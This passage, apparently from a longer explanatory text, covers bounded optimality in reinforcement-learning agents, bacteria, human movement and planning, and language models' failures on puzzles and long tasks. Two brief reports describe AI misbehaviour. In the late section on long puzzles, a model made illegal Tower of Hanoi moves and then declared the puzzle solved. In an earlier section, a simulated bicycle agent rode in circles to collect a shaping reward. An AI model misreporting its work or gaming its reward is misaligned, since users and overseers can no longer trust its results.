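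This shows that a reward for play can increase an agent's success, but not that animals became playful for this reason. Separate evidence suggests that some curiosity is innate. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food, and hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating. But an animal with unlimited computation would also have reason to explore a place it knew nothing about. As with bounded optimality, the explanation can also be made to fit almost any appetite by assuming a limit that would make the appetite useful. Researchers would therefore need to measure the animal's limits separately, such as how many steps ahead it can plan.

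### The cost of finding a better reward

Sorg and colleagues did not count the computation they used to find the best weights in the bird experiments. An agent that had to find the weights itself might do better to use that time for planning. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) tested this by dividing each agent's computing time between learning a good internal reward and planning with it.

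In a small foraging task, the divided agents did better than agents planning with the designer's reward when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning further ahead with the designer's reward worked better. In the board game Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per decision for an agent with the largest planning settings. Even so, agents that learned a reward and planned less beat the opponent more often than agents that spent the same time on planning alone. All of them played against one fixed opponent, so the learned rewards may not work as well against others. The method failed in one version of a simulated taxi task, where the planning part was still learning its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the planning part's changing behaviour misled the part that was learning the reward.

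A designer who guesses a reward instead of searching for one can make the agent perform worse. Sorg describes how researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small reward for moving in the right direction. They did not penalize it for moving in the wrong direction, so it rode in circles. Researchers later found a class of additional rewards that never change which policy is optimal, which prevents this problem. But these rewards mainly help an agent learn faster, whereas the bird that could not see distant worms needed a lasting change in its goal.

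### When the agent or its environment changes

The best reward for a limited agent can depend on how long the agent lives. Sorg simulated an agent that could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 each. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn. For agents that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward strongly favoured worms and penalized fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences, because there was too little time to profit from learning to fish. For agents that lived 26,000 steps or more, it favoured fish and penalized worms. The switch came at longer lifespans for agents that acted at random more often, since they tended to eat the bait before they could fish with it.

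If an agent with the reward for 25,000 steps lived for 50,000 steps, it would keep eating worms and collect about 2,000 by the designer's measure. An agent with the reward for 26,000 steps would collect roughly 2,800 over the same lifetime, assuming it earned nothing while learning to fish, matched the worm-eater's total at step 26,000 and kept earning at the same rate from fishing.

Some rewards work in more than one environment. Sorg and colleagues gave a bird a reward that penalized it for entering places its model predicted badly. They tuned this reward separately for a grid with a dark room, where the bird could not tell two squares apart, and for a grid with a fan that blew it away from the worm. In the windy grid, the bird earned 0.0782 worms per step with the reward tuned for the dark room, 0.0806 with the reward tuned for the windy grid, and 0.0335 with the designer's own reward.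 However, the bird was the same in both grids, and both had the same kind of difficulty, a place the bird's model misrepresented.

Improving an agent can also make its internal reward unsuitable. Suppose the designer of the bird with weights of 0.989 and 0.147 upgrades it to see distant worms. It can now plan the shortest route to each one, but its internal reward has not changed. An action it last took 100 steps ago still earns 0.98, while one it took two steps ago earns 0.49, a difference of more than three times the reward for eating. The upgraded bird may therefore pass up a worm it can see to do something it hasn't done for a while, and planning further ahead would not change this.

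## Movement and planning in living things

The simulated bird's designers wrote down the reward it pursued, but the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no such formula. It has a goal only in the sense that it moves towards sugars and amino acids as if trying to reach higher concentrations of them.

### Climbing a gradient without steering

The cell can only swim in a roughly straight line, which biologists call a run, or tumble, which leaves it facing in a random new direction. It cannot turn towards food. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown reported that they had followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs towards a higher concentration lasted longer than other runs.

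This difference in run length is enough to move the cell up the gradient. Suppose a cell can move only up or down the gradient and is equally likely to go either way after a tumble. Its runs last 1.2 seconds on average going up and 1 second going down. On average, one run each way takes 2.2 seconds and leaves the cell higher by the distance it swims in 0.2 seconds. Ignoring the time it spends tumbling, the cell therefore climbs at 0.2/2.2, or 9%, of its swimming speed. It only has to tumble less often while the concentration is rising, and doesn't need to work out which way is up.

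The cell detects changes in concentration over time. Molecules bind to receptors on its surface, the receptors alter the activity of enzymes called kinases, and the kinases alter the chance of a tumble. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information reaches the kinases. They tracked swimming cells to find out which concentration changes a cell normally meets. Then they held hundreds of cells still, changed the concentration around them and recorded how the kinases responded.

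A typical cell obtained only about 0.002 bits of information per second where the concentration rose by 10% per millimetre, and about 0.035 bits per second where it rose by 40%. A cell would need one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second, to know before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. Even in the steeper gradient, it takes almost half a minute to collect one bit.

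Mattingly and colleagues also derived the greatest speed v at which a cell that only runs and tumbles can climb a shallow gradient, if it gets I bits per second:

v/v₀ ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I/(12D)).

Here v₀ is the swimming speed, D measures how quickly the cell drifts off its heading during a run, and F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how long the cell runs and tumbles (0.53 for a typical cell). At 0.01 bits per second, the limit is about 6% of the swimming speed. Because of the square root, halving the information lowers the limit by only 29%. The cells climbed at about 66% of the limit for the information they had.

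*E. coli* cells capture far less information about a chemical gradient than physics allows. Molecules arrive at the cell's surface at random times, which limits what even a perfect sensor could learn. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that the kinases encoded at most about 1.4% of the information in the arriving molecules in very shallow gradients, and up to about 10% where the concentration rose by 40% per millimetre. Random fluctuations in the cell's own signalling destroyed the rest. Howard Berg and Edward Purcell had argued in the 1970s that bacteria come close to the physical limit. By the square-root rule, a cell that kept all the information in the arriving molecules would have a speed limit at least eight times as high in a very shallow gradient.

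So the cell is close to the best possible if we treat its noisy signalling as a fixed part of the machine, and far from it otherwise. Bounded optimality in general faces this difficulty of choosing the bounds. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the noise. The receptors have to work over a wide range of concentrations and detect several substances, and a more precise pathway might use more energy than it saves. They also propose measuring individual cells and mutants. If some of them get closer to the physical limit, the cell's parts don't make the noise unavoidable, and energy use or competing tasks are a better explanation.

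### Aiming with an unsteady hand

People can steer, but their movements vary from one attempt to the next. In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed that the noise in a motor command grows with the size of the command. Suppose the standard deviation of a push is 10% of its strength. A single push of 10 then has a standard deviation of 1. Four separate pushes of 2.5 have a standard deviation of 0.25 each, and if their errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.5. Spreading the effort out halves the scatter. (If every push had a standard deviation of 1 whatever its strength, splitting it into four would double the scatter.)

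A person who has to move quickly has less time to spread out the effort, so they need larger motor commands and their movements are less accurate. Harris and Wolpert argued that people's smooth eye and arm movements minimize the scatter in where the movement ends, given the time available.

A person can also allow for her scatter when she chooses where to aim. Suppose she earns 1 point for touching a strip two centimetres wide, loses 5 points for touching anywhere to the left of it, and gets nothing for touching to the right. Her touches follow a normal distribution around her aim with standard deviation σ. If she aims m centimetres to the right of the strip's centre, her expected score is

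Φ((1 − m)/σ) − 6Φ(−(1 + m)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Moving the aim slightly to the right costs her 1 point whenever it carries a touch over the right edge, and gains her 6 points whenever it carries one over the left edge, from −5 to 1. At the best aim these effects balance, so touches fall six times as densely at the right edge as at the left. This gives

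m = σ² × (ln 6)/2, or about 0.9σ².

| Spread σ (cm) | Best aim, right of centre (cm) | Average score aiming at centre | Average score with best aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.37 |

Doubling the spread quadruples the shift. With a spread of 1 centimetre, she loses points on average by aiming at the centre but gains points by aiming just inside the right edge. If her spread exceeds about 1.06 centimetres, she should aim outside the strip, although she would still like every touch to land inside it.

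In that case, when we divide the gap into the three losses described earlier, we should value each aim by its average result. With a spread of 1.2 centimetres, the best aim is 1.29 centimetres from the centre, and if she aims there, all of her loss comes from execution. A perfectly accurate touch at that point would earn nothing. If we valued her aim by what a perfect touch would earn, she would seem to have chosen an action worth 0 when one worth 1 was available, and we would wrongly blame poor computation for the lost point, even though no other aim would have done better on average.

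Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested people on a two-dimensional version of this task, in which they had under a second to touch a small target on a screen. When a penalty region lay beside the target, people aimed away from the target's centre, and further away when the penalty was larger. Most scored close to the maximum that the scatter in their movements allowed.

Darts players seem to do this less well. The treble 20 is the highest-scoring part of the board, but as Science Focus' *Where on the dartboard should useless players aim?* explains, a player who misses the 20 to either side scores only 5 or 1. The 19 has better neighbours, 3 and 7. Ignoring the trebles, suppose a dart hits the number aimed at with probability p and otherwise lands on either neighbour with equal probability. Aiming at 20 then scores 3 + 17p on average, and aiming at 19 scores 5 + 14p.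 A player who misses more than one time in three therefore scores more on average by aiming at the 19.

In *A Statistician Plays Darts* (2011), Ryan Tibshirani, Andrew Price and Jonathan Taylor treat each throw as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution and compute the average score for every possible aim. A very accurate player should aim at the treble 20. As the spread of the throws grows, the best aim jumps to the treble 19, almost on the opposite side of the board, and then moves towards the middle, ending slightly to the left of the bullseye.

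Tibshirani, Price and Taylor say that most players aim for the highest-scoring region whatever their skill. In the simplified example, with p at one half, a player loses half a point per dart by aiming at 20 instead of 19. This loss comes from limited computation, because the player could have chosen a better target with the same unsteady hand. Results in darts and the pointing task may differ because the pointing task rewards small adjustments. On a dartboard, moving her aim slightly away from the treble 20 would not lead a player to the treble 19.

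The shape of the scatter also matters. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, study players whose horizontal and vertical accuracy differ, which they consider more realistic. The 20 is a narrow wedge at the top of the board, so darts that scatter mainly up and down will often stay within it. If they scatter just as far sideways, many will land in the neighboring 5 and 1.

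### Leaving branches unexplored

A person planning several moves ahead faces a different limit, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of moves. Psychologists who use resource-rational analysis take into account the time and effort of deliberation, as Good's type II rationality does. They look for the way of planning that gives the best results after subtracting a penalty for that time and effort, and then compare it with how people plan.

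People may use a shortcut because it scores well on this measure, or because they would use it anyway. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave people a task that required a sequence of choices, with gains and losses along the way. When people evaluated a sequence in their heads, they stopped at a large loss and did not consider what would follow it. This is called pruning, because the possible sequences branch like a tree.

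A tree for eight steps with two choices at each step has 510 moves. If one of the two first moves brings a large loss, pruning everything after it removes 254 of them. If no later gain could make up for the loss, this pruning doesn't make the chosen plan any worse.

Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, while another loses 20 and then gains 20. Someone who prunes the first route, by not looking past the loss of 70, takes the second and ends up with 0 instead of 70. Huys and colleagues found that people kept pruning even when it was "overwhelmingly counterproductive". They call this response Pavlovian because large losses trigger it by reflex. A planner who weighed the effort saved by pruning against the reward lost would have stopped when it sacrificed too much reward.

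Loss aversion, the tendency to count losses more heavily than gains, does not explain the result. In the example, someone who counts every loss double still takes the first route, because she values it at −140 + 140 = 0 and the second at −40 + 20 = −20. Huys and colleagues found pruning in addition to any loss aversion.

Some researchers have suggested that the reflex depends on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and that people with less serotonin prune less and so accept more bad outcomes. The evidence is indirect. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* acknowledges that its researchers did not measure neurochemistry, so they could not tell whether their depressed participants had a serotonin problem.

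### Planning in a simpler maze

A planner can also save effort by leaving out parts of the problem before she starts. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose a simplified version of the task, make a plan for that version and carry it out in the real one. The best simplification has the highest value of

U(plan made with the simplification) − C(simplification),

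where U measures how well the plan works in the real task and C is the cost of keeping the simplification in mind.

Suppose a maze has ten walls. A person who ignores all of them keeps running into them and takes 16 steps to get out. If she takes one particular wall into account, she needs 12 steps. Taking a second into account reduces this to 11, and the other eight make no difference. If keeping a wall in mind takes as much effort as 1.5 steps, her total effort is equal to 16 steps with no walls in mind, 13.5 with one, 14 with two and 26 with all ten. She should plan with one wall, although this makes her route a step longer than it could be. If keeping each wall in mind takes only as much effort as half a step, she should plan with two.

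Ho and colleagues had people plan routes through mazes on a screen and asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. So this shortcut, unlike pruning after a loss, seems to adapt to the problem. But whether it is close to optimal depends on how much effort it takes to consider each obstacle, because changing that amount changes which simplification is best, as the example shows.

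The theory also leaves open how a person finds the right simplification. Ten walls allow 1,024 simplifications, and making a plan for each would take far more work than planning once in the full maze. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which a person starts simulating with almost nothing in mind. The simulation guides where she looks next, and she adds an object only when she sees that it may affect what happens. Someone imagining a walk across a cluttered room would notice the chair in her path and never consider the lamp in the corner. The model makes useful predictions while representing only a small share of the objects, and it never compares whole simplifications.

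### How far ahead players look

People leave something out in both of these shortcuts. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied how much people plan and whether planning more helps. They used a version of noughts and crosses played on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can plan it through from the start.

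Van Opheusden and colleagues built a computer model of a player and adjusted it to fit each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns such as partly completed rows. It looks ahead by repeatedly extending the line of play that currently seems best for both sides and dropping branches with low scores. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as a distracted person would. In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves held back for testing. It also predicted, less precisely, how long people thought and where they looked.

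In one experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so an average participant would have scored about 63% against her earlier self. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session. Participants did not get better at judging how much each pattern was worth.

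Planning depth also increased among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, by roughly one move per hundred games. These users did get better at judging patterns, but they had started out worse at it than the people in the laboratory.

The results suggest that novices lose games because they look ahead too little, but not that they would win more just by thinking longer. When 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned about 0.6 of a move deeper at 20 seconds than at 5, yet they played no better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of planning deeper. Moving quickly in this experiment therefore did players little harm. The experiments did not measure the burden of mental effort, so they cannot show whether anyone's planning depth was optimal given that burden.

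The estimate of planning depth is uncertain. The model fits people best with a depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. When they added a rule that stops the search earlier, the estimated depth fell, but it still increased with expertise.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts search further or recognize more patterns. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study, centres on this dispute. Van Opheusden and colleagues think the two abilities are connected. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions. If they recognize these patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead.

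### Ten bits per second

Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) see this as part of a more general slowness. They estimate that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

Such a figure comes from counting the different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A skilled typist makes about ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Equivalently, Meister says in an interview with The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 (roughly 2¹⁰) different strings of letters in the next second.

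| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

The light-sensitive cone cells of one human eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so people act on a tiny fraction of what they could sense. The same may be true of other animals, although researchers have rarely measured them. Zheng and Meister used published recordings of a tethered fly turning in response to moving scenery to calculate a rate of 0.62 bits per second. That is about a hundredth of the rate for a single neuron in the fly's visual system. The calculation covers only one dimension of the fly's movement, and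 the rate may be higher in free flight.

Zheng and Meister use the Rubik's cube to argue that slow fingers are not what holds a typist back. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record-holder spent 5.5 seconds taking in one of them before starting the fast finger movements. People therefore seem to take in information about as slowly as they put it out.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough, however. The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten and depend on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech, but only 13 for its words. Treating every letter as equally likely would raise the typist's rate to 47 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister reject that method because typists slow down sharply when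 copying random letters. This uncertainty hardly affects their main comparison, since even 50 bits per second is less than a ten-millionth of what the eye's cones can transmit.

A more serious objection is that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised this in The New York Times (2024), saying that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". The data-rate theorem from the section on limited actions gives a lower limit for standing. A standing person can be modelled as a weight one metre above the ankles that topples unless something corrects it. In this model, a slight forward lean doubles about 4.5 times per second, so the body needs more than 4.5 bits per second to stay upright in that direction alone. (Stiff ankles provide some of the correction, so the nervous system may need less.)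 A person can stay upright while typing or talking. Sauerbrei nevertheless found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Boxuan Jiang (2026) argues that 10 bits per second is the rate at which people update their high-level choices, while the body and practised routines supply the detail. Someone solving a Rubik's cube, for example, chooses only a few turns per second, but each turn requires precise control of the fingers, which Zheng and Meister's method does not count separately. Zheng and Meister predict that people using a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals directly from the brain, would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. Jiang is less certain, because all existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies, and nobody has measured whether plans form faster inside the brain.

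An agent can think a lot and still have a low rate, just as it can still have low policy complexity. A four-in-a-row player who compares lines of play for 20 seconds and then picks one of at most 36 squares has a rate of at most 0.26 bits per second.

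## Limits of computation and action in AI systems

A language model asked to book a flight can fail in three ways: it may not work out which flight is best, it may name the best flight in its reasoning and then book another, or it may have no way to make a booking. More time to reason could help it choose a flight, but it can't book one without access to a booking system. These failures are easier to tell apart in a language model than in an animal, because many models write out their reasoning before they act.

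### Plans that are hard to find

A test can show that a model failed to find a plan only if the model has every move it needs and enough room to write the answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle that meets both conditions. Three actors and their three agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The solution takes 11 crossings. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve it, even when it could reason at length first. In puzzles of this kind, it made only about four valid crossings before its first mistake.

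In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each of several versions of a river-crossing puzzle. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although it reasoned longest about those.

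With four seats, the solver can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so each round trip moves one more pair to the far side. With three seats, only one complete pair fits in the boat, and if that pair has to bring the boat back, the trip achieves nothing. The solver has to split pairs and search for one of the few sequences that never break the rule. Gemini's difficulty therefore came much more from how few plans work than from the length of the plan.

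### Stating one action and taking another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game with a set of buttons. Each button pays a random reward around its own fixed average, and the model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It has to divide them between the best button so far and others that might be better. A standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button a score equal to its average reward plus a bonus for having had few presses. A common choice for the bonus is

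√(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. Suppose red has averaged 0.5 over ten presses and blue paid 0.3 on its only press. Red scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 and blue scores 0.3 + 2.19 = 2.49, so the method presses blue. A button with no presses has an unlimited bonus and always comes first.

Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time, but it then pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In another 58% (64% in the paper's introduction), it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. That button can differ from the right one only if the model has never pressed the right one. So in most of the errors, the model had identified an untried button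 as the right one but pressed one it had already tried.

This gap is systematic, but it is hard to tell whether the value is lost in computation or execution. If the model selects its action by writing out the scores, the loss comes from execution. But the written scores may have little influence on which button it presses. The model may respond mainly to the rewards listed in its prompt, in which case it selected the wrong button and the loss is computational. The case also resembles weakness of will, except that a score written on instruction is weaker evidence of a judgement than a person's sincere statement.

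The models also explored too little without instructions to use UCB. With ten buttons, the 27-billion and 9-billion models tried 6.5 on average, and the 2-billion model tried four. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons. When one button appeared very often in its history, the smallest model pressed it again up to 96% of the time, regardless of the rewards, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this repetition comes from the models' initial training, in which they learn to imitate text.

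They then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding reasoning that led to good presses. The 2-billion model's coverage of the buttons rose by 12%. When its history contained at most ten repetitions of a button, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. With more repetitions, it still strongly favored that button. Adding a reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. This is another case where a limited agent does better with a reward that differs from its designer's.

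Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the largest model but trained the smaller ones, and they mainly report how much the smaller models explored and how much reward they got. The simplest remedy they tried, having the agent press every button once at the start, was also the most effective. With it, the largest model did almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently use information about the buttons but did not seek it out.

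### Carrying out a supplied plan

A model that acts on its plan may still fail to finish it. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. All t steps then succeed with probability pᵗ. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps when p = 0.99.

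| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,930 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps.

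To test execution without planning, Sinha and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without being allowed to reason in writing. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, which is the easiest because the total starts at zero. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its reliability were constant, that would mean about 95% per turn. Sinha and colleagues call these mistakes execution failures. By the definitions used for the dial, a wrong sum is usually a loss from computation, because the model never found the right total.

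Assuming that errors at each step are independent can make the estimated chance of finishing a long task too low or too high. Suppose a model never fails on half of all tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the rest. Its average reliability is 99% per step, which would give it a 37% chance of completing 100 steps if errors were independent. But it completes all of the 100-step tasks in the first half and 13% of those in the second, or 57% overall. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes will also do better than the estimate. A model that becomes less reliable as a task goes on will do worse than an estimate based on its early reliability.

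Sinha and colleagues found two reasons reliability falls. They wrote artificial histories for the models, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, many models did worse than at the start, apparently because the text was longer. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors still made them less accurate.

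If one mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning can't lower the chance of success, because the history contains no mistakes until the task has failed. Self-conditioning matters when each mistake does separate damage. For example, an agent that enters 500 invoices and gets the tenth wrong may get many later ones wrong too.

Writing out their reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to do so. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Deleting old turns from the history also helped, but this works only if the latest turns contain everything the model needs. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results, since they made mistakes while checking and ran out of room sooner.

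Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, none of the large models could reliably add more than six numbers. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, Grok 4 could add 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a reliability of about 99.99% per number. Because a list of numbers doesn't have to be added one at a time, Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar, and without reasoning the models could not multiply even two matrices.

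### The dispute over long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* became controversial mainly because of the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Shojaee and colleagues asked models for the full list of moves, 25 times per puzzle size, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to near zero as the number of disks grew.

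Near this point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test did not separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to write out a long answer. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a long enough solution exceeds the model's output limit. The last column of the table gives the chance that a list contains no errors if each move is 99% reliable, independently of the others.

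| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

No model with a limit of 64,000 tokens could have written the answer for 15 disks, but the answer for eight disks takes up less than a twentieth of that limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, but suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long.

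Lawsen's explanation fits unfinished lists better than wrong ones, because a model that was only saving space would have left a correct but incomplete list. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 with eight disks and within the first hundred or so moves with ten. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

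Another possible explanation, based on the table, is that each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a model with constant reliability per move would seem to collapse within a few disks. This probably explains some of the result, but not all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If it had the same chance of a mistake on every move, and made its first mistake after about 40 moves on average, it would have solved that puzzle less than half the time. Its reliability per move must therefore have been lower in larger puzzles. Random word choice was not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model failed at eight disks, where it had previously succeeded 18% of the time.

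Later tests mostly support the claim that output limits do not explain the failures at around eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards. They usually obeyed the rules but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave the puzzle to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models and found that none of their answers were cut off. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting seven disks. It made an illegal move at step 23 and more after that, then reported the puzzle solved after 63 moves, although seven disks require at least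 127.

Lawsen was right that some of the river-crossing puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, have no solution. This is a clear case of a missing action, because a boat with four seats would make them solvable. The best available answer was that the puzzle was impossible, and the scoring program would have marked that as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped these versions. They point out that the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

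### Tools and longer tasks

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens and accuracy was very high, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate it firmly. An agent that can run such a program can produce all 32,767 moves without writing out each one, an option that an agent limited to listing moves lacks.

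Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the models' training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They wanted to know what a model can work out unaided, whereas someone deciding whether to give an agent a job wants to know what it can do with the tools it will have. The program also both gets around the output limit and tracks the disks, which the models did badly, so a better score with code does not show which of the two limits caused the earlier failures.

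Tools can also make up for limited memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) studies state space models, which compress all their input into a fixed-size memory. It trains these and other models to use an external memory for multiplication, logic problems and the Tower of Hanoi, and argues that tools let state space models solve problems longer than those in their training data. But an agent still has to reliably call the right tool at the right time. It also needs information about which actions are available. When Schmied and colleagues trained a model to play noughts and crosses, it played well only if they listed the legal moves in its prompt.

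*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists four bounds on agents that make up their plans as they go: their action vocabulary, interfaces, permissions and computing power. Permissions differ from the others because designers often restrict them on purpose. For example, better planning won't let an assistant send emails if it is only allowed to draft them, and its designer may be content with the resulting loss.

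The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives an estimate of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR (May 2026) estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours.

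If failures came independently and at a constant rate, the failure rate would have dropped from about 1.2% to at most 0.07% per minute of human work. The newer model may still make many mistakes without failing the task, because an agent working on software can often run its code, see an error and fix it. These estimates do not show how well Claude Mythos Preview would list the moves for an eight-disk puzzle without tools.

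### Errors that vary from run to run

A model that fails a long task may fail in the same way every time or differently on each attempt. Hägele and colleagues studied this by splitting error into bias and variance, as described earlier. They collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, and calculated the share of the error that came from variance. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety.

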